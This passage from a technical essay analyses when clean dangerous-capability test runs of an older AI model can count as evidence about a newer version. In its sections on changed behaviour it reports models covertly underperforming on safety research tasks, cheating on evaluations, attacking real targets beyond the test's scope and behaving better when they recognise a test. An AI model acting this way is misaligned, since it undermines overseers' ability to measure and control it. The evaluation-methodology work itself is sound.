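- It scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks of both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that the developer could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and no other reason to think that the risk has risen.

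The developer must explain in its report to the AI Office how both models meet these conditions and allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete everything it had skipped.

In return, the code does not require the developer to have independent outsiders evaluate the model before release, give them free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also does not have to update that report every six months. But it must still assess the model before release and run its own evaluations, and the code has no provision for replacing new runs with old clean ones.

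The code is far more permissive than IEC 61508, which requires an identical system. But it is less precise than a conservative Bayesian claim because it does not specify how confident the developer must be that the new model is no more dangerous, or how small a negligible margin is. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, two models that each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly will often differ by about two percentage points by luck, which is more than a rise in a rare capability from 0.1% to 1%.

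The benchmark condition excludes most new flagship models, for which a claim of no increased danger would be hardest to defend. Small increases are harder to control. The code is unclear on whether a model that qualifies through this comparison can become the reference for the next one. If it can, ten successive versions that each raise a capability rate by 10% would multiply it by about 2.6, even if each increase looked minor.

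## How a new version stops being comparable with the old one

A test run records a success only if the model makes a real attempt, the attempt works under the test's conditions, and the grader notices. The recorded success rate is therefore roughly

effort × ability × detection,

where effort is the probability of a real attempt, ability is the probability that a real attempt works, and detection is the probability that the grader scores a success as one. If a model makes a real attempt half the time, succeeds in 2% of those attempts and has a grader that catches 90% of its successes, its recorded rate is 0.9%. That is below the 1% threshold, although the model's real attempts succeed at twice the threshold rate.

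An update to the model or a change to the test can alter any of these quantities. If the new version has a higher success rate than the old one, including old clean runs makes false clearance more likely. Pooling can also cause a false alarm, in which the evaluator withholds clearance from a safe model, when the archive contains successes that the new version would no longer produce.

### Jumps in capability

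OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on AISI's hardest simulated network, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt. The network, called Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it and, unlike in its earlier networks, did not plant a weak path. A model starts on an attacker's computer without login credentials and has to recover a scrambled administrator password from the company's research systems.

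*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while Sol failed every attempt. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the network.

If Sol had failed 12 runs, an evaluator who started from a flat prior and treated the next model's runs as exchangeable with Sol's would have given that model a 7% chance of succeeding on its first run. The evaluator would have put the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs at about one in five million.

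With 300 clean runs of the old version, as in the running example, full pooling would have cleared the new model without a test. A single run of the new model would have exposed the mistake. Under the mixture prior with a flat vague part, a success on the first run lowers the weight on the old results from 50% to 0.7%. Even full pooling would have led to the right decision after 12 successes, although it would have estimated the success rate at about 4% when the model had succeeded on every run.

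A rise from 0.01% to 2% is much harder to notice. The old version would have a 97% chance of producing 300 clean runs in a row. The new version's rate is twice the threshold, but most of its runs would still be clean. The table gives the chance that every fresh run is clean.

| New version's rate | 12 runs | 40 runs | 148 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 28% | 1.5% | under 0.01% |
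| 2% | 78% | 45% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 89% | 67% | 23% |

The mixture prior clears a model after 40 clean runs, so it would pass the 2% version almost half the time.

Results on easier tasks may give little warning of a jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares Sol and GPT-6 Astra on individual hacking tasks. Average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection.

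Modest gains on single steps can produce a large gain on a long task. If a task has 30 steps and the model gets one try at each, a success rate of 85% per step gives a 0.8% chance of finishing. At 99% per step, the chance is 74%. Real agents can retry failed steps, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a model could cross the 1% threshold when its single-step scores were already high.

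The difference between the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview was smaller. AISI ran both on "The Last Ones", its 32-step attack on a company network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the earlier checkpoint completed the attack in three of ten runs and the newer one in six. If both had the same success rate, the newer one would lead by at least that much by chance 18% of the time.

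The newer checkpoint also completed three of ten runs on an industrial control network that no earlier model had solved. A model with a 30% success rate would fail all of its runs 17% of the time in a set of five and 3% of the time in a set of ten, so ten new runs would usually be enough to detect a change of that size.

### Changed test conditions

The tests change as well as the models. The Zero Energy models began with more access than AISI intended. Help Net Security explains that a router misconfiguration let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines outside. Mathur reports that AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test starting positions both outside and inside the network.

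Runs that start inside will measure different abilities from runs that start outside. If an evaluator counted successes from inside as evidence against a newer model that starts outside, this would bias the result towards a false alarm. Using runs without a success from outside as evidence about a model that starts inside would bias the result towards false clearance.

Internet access has changed too. OpenAI says AISI gave models live internet access in its July 2026 tests so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that such access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

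The Zero Energy runs were offline. If internet access makes a task easier, a model that never succeeds in online tests will probably fail offline too, but a lack of successes offline is weaker evidence about a model that will be used with internet access. Relying on offline results for such a model makes it more likely that a dangerous capability will be missed.

Token budgets also affect ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on computation changes the difficulty of tasks agents can solve and how fast the most capable models appear to improve. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that performance on "The Last Ones" was still rising with the number of tokens, even for the best models.

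GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 50 million, which AISI has used for its harder capture-the-flag tasks, would have stopped at least half of those runs before they succeeded. Relying on clean runs made under that limit would therefore make false clearance more likely.

Changing the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and collects its answers, can also move a benchmark score by more than five percentage points, according to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026). A rise from 50% to 55% multiplies the odds of success by about 1.2. The same increase in odds would raise the success rate for a rare capability from 0.9% to 1.1%, across the threshold.

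Developers also improve safeguards at the same time as the model, which makes versions harder to compare. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol.

With refusals at those levels, a model's ability could rise almost fivefold without raising the recorded success rate. An evaluator who took the steady rate to mean steady ability would be wrong, and anyone who got around the refusals would have the more capable model. If the evaluator only wants to assess the model with its safeguards, the earlier results could instead overstate the risk, because successes from before the safeguards improved would count against a version that now refuses.

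A new grader changes which runs count as successes. If it catches only 80% of successes, a model at the 1% threshold has a measured success rate of 0.8%, and the evaluator needs 373 runs with no recorded success instead of 299. If it wrongly scores 0.5% of failures as successes, a harmless model would fail the 299-run test 78% of the time.

Cheating makes consistent grading difficult. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer by an unintended route may or may not have shown the dangerous capability, and graders can reasonably disagree. If the scoring rules change between versions, regrading old transcripts under the new rules would show whether a change in the success rate came from the model or from the scoring.

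### Changed behaviour under test

A model can also perform below its ability. OpenAI's report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, found that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some work without saying so. OpenAI gave it matched pairs of coding tasks, with one task in each pair framed as safety research and the other as research on making AI more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capability framing. Another model, Sol, showed essentially no gap.

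IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese account of the same report, says that the paired tasks used the same code and differed only in names, comments and documentation. Most of the gap remained when OpenAI excluded open refusals, but it almost vanished when OpenAI also excluded all runs where the model's reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the most likely explanation and found no evidence that the model was hiding its ability in order to influence decisions about its release.

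These were research tasks rather than dangerous-capability tests. If the same proportional loss affected such a test, a model able to succeed in 1% of runs would succeed in only about 0.6%. It would pass the 299-run test 15% of the time instead of 5%. The evaluator couldn't use Sol's results to work out the size of the correction, because Sol didn't behave this way.

Changes in how often models refuse can have the opposite effect on old results. AISI found that two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused to help with safety research, although refusals had been frequent in its earlier rounds of testing. If an old model's clean runs were mostly refusals, they are weak evidence about what it could do, and even weaker evidence about a successor that attempts the tasks. Counting those runs would make evaluators more likely to clear a dangerous model.

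Some tests measure what a model chooses to do, and choices can change quickly between versions. AISI simulated hacking tasks in which a model could attack software suppliers outside the agreed target. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack in a small set of tests, while Sol did in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra completed these attacks much less often when the instructions said that anything not listed was off limits, so a small change in wording can also stop old runs from being comparable with new ones.

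The same problem arose during an AISI hacking test in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test network and took actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic later replayed one of the runs from shortly before an attack. Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

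*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

If training made the newer models safer, counting their predecessor's attacks against them makes a false alarm more likely. If the models instead behaved well because they recognised a test, their clean runs are poor evidence about ordinary use, and relying on those runs raises the risk of clearing an unsafe model.

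Models have become more aware of being tested over several generations. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier Anthropic models at recognising tests, and that Mythos Preview appears more aware than Opus 4.6. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

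More realistic tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a setup whose runs none of the tested models could reliably tell apart from real use. But old runs from a less convincing setup would still not be comparable with new runs from this one.

A run in which the model succeeds at a dangerous task is easier to interpret than one in which it doesn't, even if the model suspects a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes the situation is simulated.

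### Leaked tasks

If test tasks or their solutions get into a model's training data, the model may remember an answer it could not have worked out. Its performance then improves more on the leaked tasks than on new ones, so the test makes the new version look more dangerous than it is.

ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, is a possible example. OpenAI reports a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on the company blog noze, contrasts this with 39.0% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Leakage could explain some of the difference, since the model is less likely to have seen the newer vulnerabilities in training, but the newer tasks could also be harder. The two scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

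Replacing leaked tasks stops the model from relying on remembered answers, but it also changes what the test measures. If the new tasks are easier for a model that hasn't seen the answers, counting earlier failures makes the evaluator more likely to wrongly clear the model. If they are harder, counting earlier successes makes a false alarm more likely. The evaluator could check which is true by running the old model version on some of the new tasks, provided that version is still available and sometimes succeeds.

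### Selective records

Even if the model and the test stay the same, old results can mislead if someone chose which ones to keep. Suppose a developer tests ten versions 300 times each, and each version shows the dangerous capability in 1% of attempts on average. The chance that at least one version never shows it in its 300 tests is about 40%. If the developer kept only the results with no sign of the capability, a dangerous model would look safe.

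Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that developers' own benchmark scores may be more favourable than independent ones, and that public records contain more results for popular models and benchmarks. Developers usually want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, but they benefit from low scores on dangerous-capability tests. The same bias towards favourable results would therefore hide successes on these tests and make it more likely that a dangerous model is wrongly cleared.

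Leaving out unfinished runs can also bias the results. AISI's count for GPT-6 Astra covers 11 completed runs because an infrastructure problem cut the twelfth short. Excluding that run does no harm if the fault was unrelated to its outcome. But faults that occur at random times interrupt long runs more often than short ones. If successful runs take days and failed runs end early, leaving out interrupted runs would remove successes more often than failures.

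An evaluator can guard against this by recording every run that started and why it ended. If a run was cut off before it finished, its outcome is unknown, so the cautious choice is to repeat it or to count it as a success when calculating the highest plausible success rate.

### How quickly old results lose value

The faster models improve, the sooner earlier results become misleading. OpenAI's score on its capture-the-flag tests rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, which is about an 8.6-fold increase in the odds of success. If the odds on a rare dangerous task rose equally fast, it would take about 2,500 runs of the old version without a success to show that the new version's success rate was below 1%.

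Some updates bring a smaller change. The Decoder reports that on AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.4% of the time and GPT-5.5 71.4%. The odds of success rose 2.3-fold, so the old version would need about 670 clean runs. The 300 runs in the running example would be too few in both cases.

AISI reports that the length of the tasks models can complete on their own in its cyber tests has been doubling every few months, that the doubling has sped up, and that recent models exceeded its earlier trends. Its forecasts of cyber progress also proved too low, although it kept raising them throughout 2026, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. An adjustment based on past growth would therefore have been too small, making it more likely that a dangerous model would be wrongly cleared.

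Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected the scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model largely determine all its scores. They also found that a new model's scores are easier to predict from recent models than from older ones. An evaluator with results from several versions therefore has reason to give more weight to the latest ones.

Predictions of this kind are still too rough for a 1% threshold. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested their method on 27 models, using only data from before each model's release and five of that model's scores. Half the predictions were off by more than 4.8 percentage points. That accuracy may be good enough to place a model on a leaderboard, but it can't distinguish a capability rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

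### Updates that may be close enough

Many new versions are much closer to their predecessors than GPT-6 Astra was to Sol. A developer may fix a small fault, fine-tune a model (train it briefly on extra data) for a particular customer, or release a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Restarting the count of clean runs for each of these could waste a lot of testing.

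If an update is known to raise the odds of success by at most 10%, 328 clean runs of the original are enough to show that the updated version's success rate is below 1%, compared with 299 to show the same for the original alone. Almost all the earlier evidence would still apply to the update, but the 10% limit is hard to justify.

Small variants of a model tend to score similarly on ordinary benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only one setting of each model in their data, because otherwise their method could have predicted one variant's score almost directly from another's. GPT-6.2 Astra also performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Both models solved Zero Energy in every completed run.

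The Zero Energy results also show how a time limit could make the same two models look very different. Under a 20-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have finished more than half its runs, because its median run took 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra, whose median run took 42.6 hours, would have finished fewer than half. Clean runs of the slower model under that limit would have been poor evidence about the faster one.

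The main argument for treating a quantised copy as comparable with the original is that rounding a model's numbers gives it no new training data, so there is little reason to expect a new skill. Rounding could still change how often the model refuses. If it refused less, it could succeed more often in tests even if its ability stayed the same or fell slightly. Earlier results from the original with its refusals in place would then bias the assessment towards wrongly clearing the copy. Results from tests with refusals removed would carry over better.

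Fine-tuning is riskier because it can give a model new knowledge. AISI studied open protein models whose developers had removed dangerous data before training, and found that the safeguard was effective but might not withstand fine-tuning. Clean test runs of such a model are evidence about the released version, but a fine-tuned copy could regain what the filtering removed. A short round of training can therefore matter more than a long one if it supplies knowledge the original lacked.

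## Checking comparability before pooling

Before pooling results from two versions, an evaluator could test whether they differ, but a test based only on the dangerous capability will miss most differences that matter. Suppose the evaluator compares the old version's 300 clean runs with 148 runs of a new version whose success rate is 1%. Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two success rates, finds an increase at the 5% level only if the new version succeeds at least three times. That happens 19% of the time, so the test would permit pooling with a dangerous version the other 81% of the time.

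Zhu and colleagues give the same warning about clinical trials, where a test for differences can have too little power in small samples. They add that the error calculation must include this first test, because chance affects whether the analyst pools the data.

Unlike an ordinary test, an equivalence test starts by assuming that the two groups differ by at least some margin, and the analyst pools only if the data rule that out. In simulations in *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* (2026), this approach kept the type I error rate within its limit, while ordinary test-then-pool exceeded it. The result may not hold for every design. *On the two-step hybrid design for augmenting randomized trials using real-world data* (2025) finds that an earlier equivalence design raises the type I error rate, although its inventors had suggested that it wouldn't.

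For a rare capability, an equivalence test would also take longer than the test it was meant to shorten. The old version's true rate could be zero, so ruling out an increase of 0.5 percentage points takes 598 runs of the new version in which the capability never appears, twice as many as a test that doesn't use the old results.

### Judging the archive before comparing outcomes

Pan (2026), in *Qualify-Then-Borrow*, proposes settling known differences between old and new data before asking whether their outcomes agree. The method has five steps:

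1. Define the target, including the population, the outcome and how to measure it.
2. Assess the old data against that target, without using the agreement between old and new outcomes.
3. Classify the old data as qualified, repairable or not qualified.
4. Use qualified data as they are, repair the repairable data and exclude the rest.
5. Apply a dynamic borrowing method to whatever remains.

Very different archives can have the same recorded outcomes, so matching outcomes alone don't justify pooling. Pan simulated two sets of old patients who both had a recorded response rate of 37%. That rate was correct for one set, but in the other only 30% of patients had responded, and a known recording error raised the figure to 37%. A robust mixture prior treated the two sets alike because it used only the recorded outcomes. Qualify-Then-Borrow excluded the second set because nobody could correct the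 error.

Pan's simulated trials had 50 treated patients and 25 current controls. When the treatment worked, the response rates were 50% for treated patients and 30% for current controls. The intended type I error rate was at most 2.5%. The results below are for 250 old controls.

| Old controls | Analysis | Type I error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully compatible | New trial only | 1.9% | 41% |
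| Fully compatible | Robust mixture | 1.7% | 59% |
| Different mix of patients | Robust mixture, no repair | 0.9% | 49% |
| Different mix of patients | Robust mixture after repair | 1.4% | 52% |

The repair compared old and new patients only within the same risk group, then weighted the groups to match the new trial.

Borrowing did much worse when the old patients differed in a way the assessment couldn't detect. With an old response rate of 15% instead of 30%, the type I error rate reached 10.0% for the mixture and 62.7% for full pooling. The mixture's error rate rose from 6.6% with 50 old patients to 10.0% with 250 because the larger archive was more informative, even though its average weight fell from 0.50 to 0.45. An evaluator faces a similar risk when a new version is more capable than the old one.

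A low type I error rate can also be misleading. When 20% of old non-responders were wrongly recorded as responders, the mixture had an error rate of 1.0% but underestimated the treatment effect by 4.8 percentage points. Excluding those data brought the error rate back to 2.3% and left power at about 40%, the same as in a trial without borrowing. In a dangerous-capability test, a grader that missed old successes would have the opposite effect, making false clearance more likely.

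An AI evaluator can correct some differences between old and new results, depending on which records survive. If the grading rules have changed, the evaluator can regrade saved transcripts. But if the old runs stopped at a lower token limit, the records don't show what the model would have done with more tokens.

A repair can also show that the archive is less informative than it looked. Suppose 250 of the 300 old runs used one kind of task and 50 used another, but the new test uses equal numbers of both. A model with a 1% success rate on the new test might succeed only on the second kind, at a rate of 2%. It would have a 36% chance of no successes in the old runs, so those 300 runs provide only as much evidence as about 100 runs with the new test's mix.

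Pan gives no numerical rule for deciding when a difference is repairable, and did not test whether different assessors would classify differences the same way. The method is better suited to small updates than to the release of a more capable flagship model, where it gives little support for borrowing earlier results. The expected increase in capability is itself a known difference, and an archive of clean runs contains no information with which to correct for it.

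### Measuring how much a method borrows

Once the evaluator has chosen a borrowing method, diagnostics can show how much the method relies on old results. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho, 2026) reviews these diagnostics for clinical trials. The main overall measure is the effective historical sample size, which is the effective sample size of the posterior minus the number of current patients.

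One of the review's examples is a trial for a form of spinal arthritis, with six control patients of its own and 513 from eight earlier studies. All the methods gave broadly similar estimates of the treatment effect, but the effective historical sample size ranged from 27 to 269. Readers who saw only the estimates would not have known that some analyses relied far more on patients from the earlier studies.

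Other diagnostics measure each source's contribution or compatibility. In the same example, several methods gave less support to a study with an 11.5% response rate than to the others, which had rates of 21.5% to 37.3%. Clean archives have no such differences. The table applies the diagnostics to the running example.

| Diagnostic | What it shows when every run is clean |
|---|---|
| Effective historical sample size | How heavily the result relies on old runs: 150 runs at half weight |
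| Estimated power-prior weight | Little change: from an average of 0.50 to 0.61 after 145 fresh runs |
| Probability that old and new versions are exchangeable | A rapid rise: from 0.50 to 0.93 after 12 fresh runs |
| Probability that both belong to the same cluster | The same rise, under the same starting assumptions |
| Estimated difference in log-odds | Mostly the prior, since no change and a large change at very low rates both fit |
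| Contribution to a unit information prior | No usable figure, because the formula treats a zero success rate as certain |

The exchangeability probability is the most misleading of these. Twelve clean runs raise it to 0.93, but a version with a true rate at the 1% threshold would produce twelve clean runs 89% of the time. The calculation compares a shared rate with a separate rate that could lie anywhere from 0 to 100%, so it has the same weakness as the mixture prior with a flat vague part. It would also give the same result for a three-year-old model as for last month's if each had 300 clean runs.

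The power-prior weight can err in the opposite direction, so a middling weight doesn't show that two versions differ. In the arthritis example, the weight stayed near 0.5 for all eight studies because there were few current controls. More data would not necessarily help. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) proves that, for the normal and binomial models it studies, a flat prior on the weight leads to an average weight of only 0.6, even with unlimited data in perfect agreement.

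Ohigashi and colleagues advise analysts to report these measures alongside a separate assessment of the old data's relevance, and not to treat a high value as proof of exchangeability. For a clean archive, the effective historical sample size is the most useful measure to report, because readers can see from it how many of the runs supporting a clearance came from another version.

### Comparing partial progress

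Models reach intermediate milestones often enough for an evaluator to measure. AISI's 32-step attack "The Last Ones" has nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the attack but completed an average of 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

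Milestones can reveal a change even when neither version completes the final task. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, labelled Elite, but success rose from 14% to 63% on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium ones and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones.

Suppose the old version reached a late milestone in 30% of runs, and the evaluator treats that rate as known. The new version gets 40 runs. If its rate is still 30%, it has a 3.2% chance of reaching the milestone in 18 or more runs, so a cutoff of 18 keeps the false alarm rate below 5%. If its rate has risen to 50%, it has about a 79% chance of reaching the cutoff. By comparison, a version whose final success rate had risen to 1% would have only a 33% chance of succeeding even once in 40 runs.

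Treating the old rate of 30% as known is reasonable if it comes from 90 of 300 runs, because Fisher's exact test, which allows for uncertainty in both rates, still gives a cutoff of 18 of 40. If the old rate came from 3 of 10 runs, the cutoff would be 27 of 40, and a version with a true rate of 50% would reach it only 2% of the time.

Milestones also show how many old runs tested the relevant ability. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes a security test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing information it had found earlier. In most of its failures, it never got far enough to have anything to reuse. Similarly, if the old version reached the last milestone in 90 of its 300 runs, the archive contains only 90 attempts at the final stage. If all 90 failed, that rules out a completion rate above 3.3% from that point. If the new version reaches the milestone in half its runs, its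 overall completion rate could be as high as 1.6%, even if it is no better at the final stage.

Two model versions can reach a milestone equally often but finish the task at different rates, because the overall rate also depends on what happens after the milestone. If both versions reach it in 30% of runs, but the chance of finishing from there rises from 0.3% in the old version to 5% in the new one, the overall rate rises from about 0.1% to 1.5%, and comparing milestone rates can't detect the change. A new version might also find a route that bypasses the milestone. A later milestone leaves less room for such changes, but models reach it less often, so comparing versions takes more runs.

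### Certifying a task from its stages

An evaluator can also test each stage separately and calculate a limit on the chance of completing the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove such limits for a task with k milestones, when every test started from a prepared position at a milestone fails. The chance of completing the task is at most

C × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k,

where p_i is the chance of passing milestone i in one attempt, and C counts the ways in which the successes could fit into the permitted number of attempts. C depends on what a failure costs the model.

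For four milestones, a 1% limit on completion and a 5% error limit, the formula gives these requirements.

| Attempts and effect of a failure | C | Clean tests per milestone | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four attempts, so no failure is possible | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 100 attempts, each failure returns the model to the start | 97 | 8 | 32 |
| 100 attempts, the model keeps its progress | 3.9 million | 106 | 424 |

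An attempt here means one try at one milestone. The reduction from 299 full runs to eight tests applies when the model gets only one try at each stage. Most AI agents can retry a failed step without starting again, and the saving can then disappear, as the last row shows.

Whether failures erase progress matters more as the number of attempts grows. Showing with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completion over a million attempts is at most one in 10,000 takes at least about 1,200 tests with no successes if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if they erase none. Either Gemini 1.0 model's ten failures at each of four milestones are enough to conclude, at the same confidence, that the chance of completion is below 1% for up to 185 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only up to ten if they erase none.

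These figures depend on strong assumptions. The model must pass every milestone in order, with no alternative route. Its chance of passing a milestone in use must also never exceed its chance in the prepared test, whatever has happened so far. The tests don't check this second assumption, called the transport assumption, and it fails if several attempts share a hidden cause. For example, suppose a model solves both stages of a two-stage task when it recognises a certain trick, which happens 10% of the time, and otherwise solves neither. Its completion rate is then 10%, not the 1% obtained by multiplying the two stage rates. The count also leaves out the work of building the prepared positions.

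An evaluator using the certificates still has to judge whether an old version's failures count for a new one. They would count only if the new version were no better at any tested stage. Since the certificate requires every test to fail, it can't include a milestone that the model reaches 30% of the time. The evaluator may leave out easy milestones, but if only one stage remains, the certificate requires 299 tests, all failures, even without retries.

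### Testing a borrowing rule on past updates

An evaluator can check a borrowing rule against earlier version changes. For each change, the evaluator applies the rule to the older version's results and a small random sample of the newer version's runs, then compares the resulting decision with the result of a full test.

Mathur reports one such case, the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to the two Astra models on Zero Energy. With a large clean archive, full pooling would fail this back-test, but any rule that required at least one clean fresh run would pass it. Back-tests should also cover updates between releases. After a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview did better than the first, AISI noted that large gains in capability don't always come with a new model.

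Testing a rule on a few updates gives only a rough estimate of how often it fails. Only updates that produced a dangerous version can reveal a false clearance. If a rule correctly stopped all ten such versions, its false clearance rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 dangerous versions without a mistake. Repeating the calculation with different selections of runs makes the estimate for each update more precise, but it doesn't increase the number of updates.

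Large jumps in success rate also make weak rules look good. A version with a 30% success rate has less than a one in a million chance of producing 40 runs without a success, so the mixture prior would pass a back-test made up of such versions. But it would still clear a version with a 1% success rate two times in three. Finding past versions near the threshold would take hundreds of runs of each, which few archives contain. An evaluator who adjusts the rule to fit past updates should set aside later updates to test it.

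### A protocol for the running example

Suppose the new version is a small update, and the 300 old runs used different tasks drawn from the same pool as the new test. The evaluator has agreed with whoever decides on release to accept a false clearance rate of up to 22.6%, in return for a shorter test. Before making any fresh runs, the evaluator fixes the following:

1. The tasks, token limit, tools, safeguards and grading rules, which define the capability rate.
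2. The classification of the old runs, made by someone who hasn't seen their outcomes and who has a record of every run that started.
3. A weight of 0.5 on the old runs, which means that the new version needs 148 clean runs.
4. The milestone that the old version reached in 90 of its 300 runs, and the cutoff of 18 in the first 40 fresh runs.
5. The consequence of each result. Any success ends the test without clearance. If the new version reaches the milestone cutoff, it needs 299 clean runs in total, including those already made.

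The evaluator also returns to 299 runs after finding that the test conditions don't match the archive's. The milestone check adds no runs because it uses the first 40 of the 148.

For a version at the 1% threshold, the overall false clearance rate is

q × 0.99^148 + (1 − q) × 0.99^299,

where q is the chance that the milestone check raises no alarm when the first 40 runs are clean. The result depends on how often the new version reaches the milestone.

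| Milestone rate of a version at the 1% threshold | Chance of an alarm after 40 clean runs | Overall false clearance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5% | 22% |
| 40% | 28% | 18% |
| 50% | 77% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 98% | 5.3% |

Reporting only the 5% error rate of the 299-run test would be wrong, because some dangerous versions never trigger that test. The check gives substantial protection when a dangerous version also makes more partial progress, but almost none when its milestone rate stays at 30%.

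Starting a fresh series of 299 runs after a success would give a dangerous version a second chance to pass. Even without the milestone check, its false clearance rate would be 22.6% plus 5% of the remaining 77.4%, or about 26%.

To keep the false clearance rate at or below 5% for every possible milestone rate, the evaluator would need 299 clean runs even without an alarm. A shorter test requires an assumption linking the milestone to the final task. If every version at or above the threshold reached the milestone in at least 60% of runs, the evaluator could require 148 clean runs without an alarm and 310 with one, and still keep the overall false clearance rate below 5%. The old version's 300 clean runs can't support this assumption because they only show how often a version without the capability reaches the milestone.
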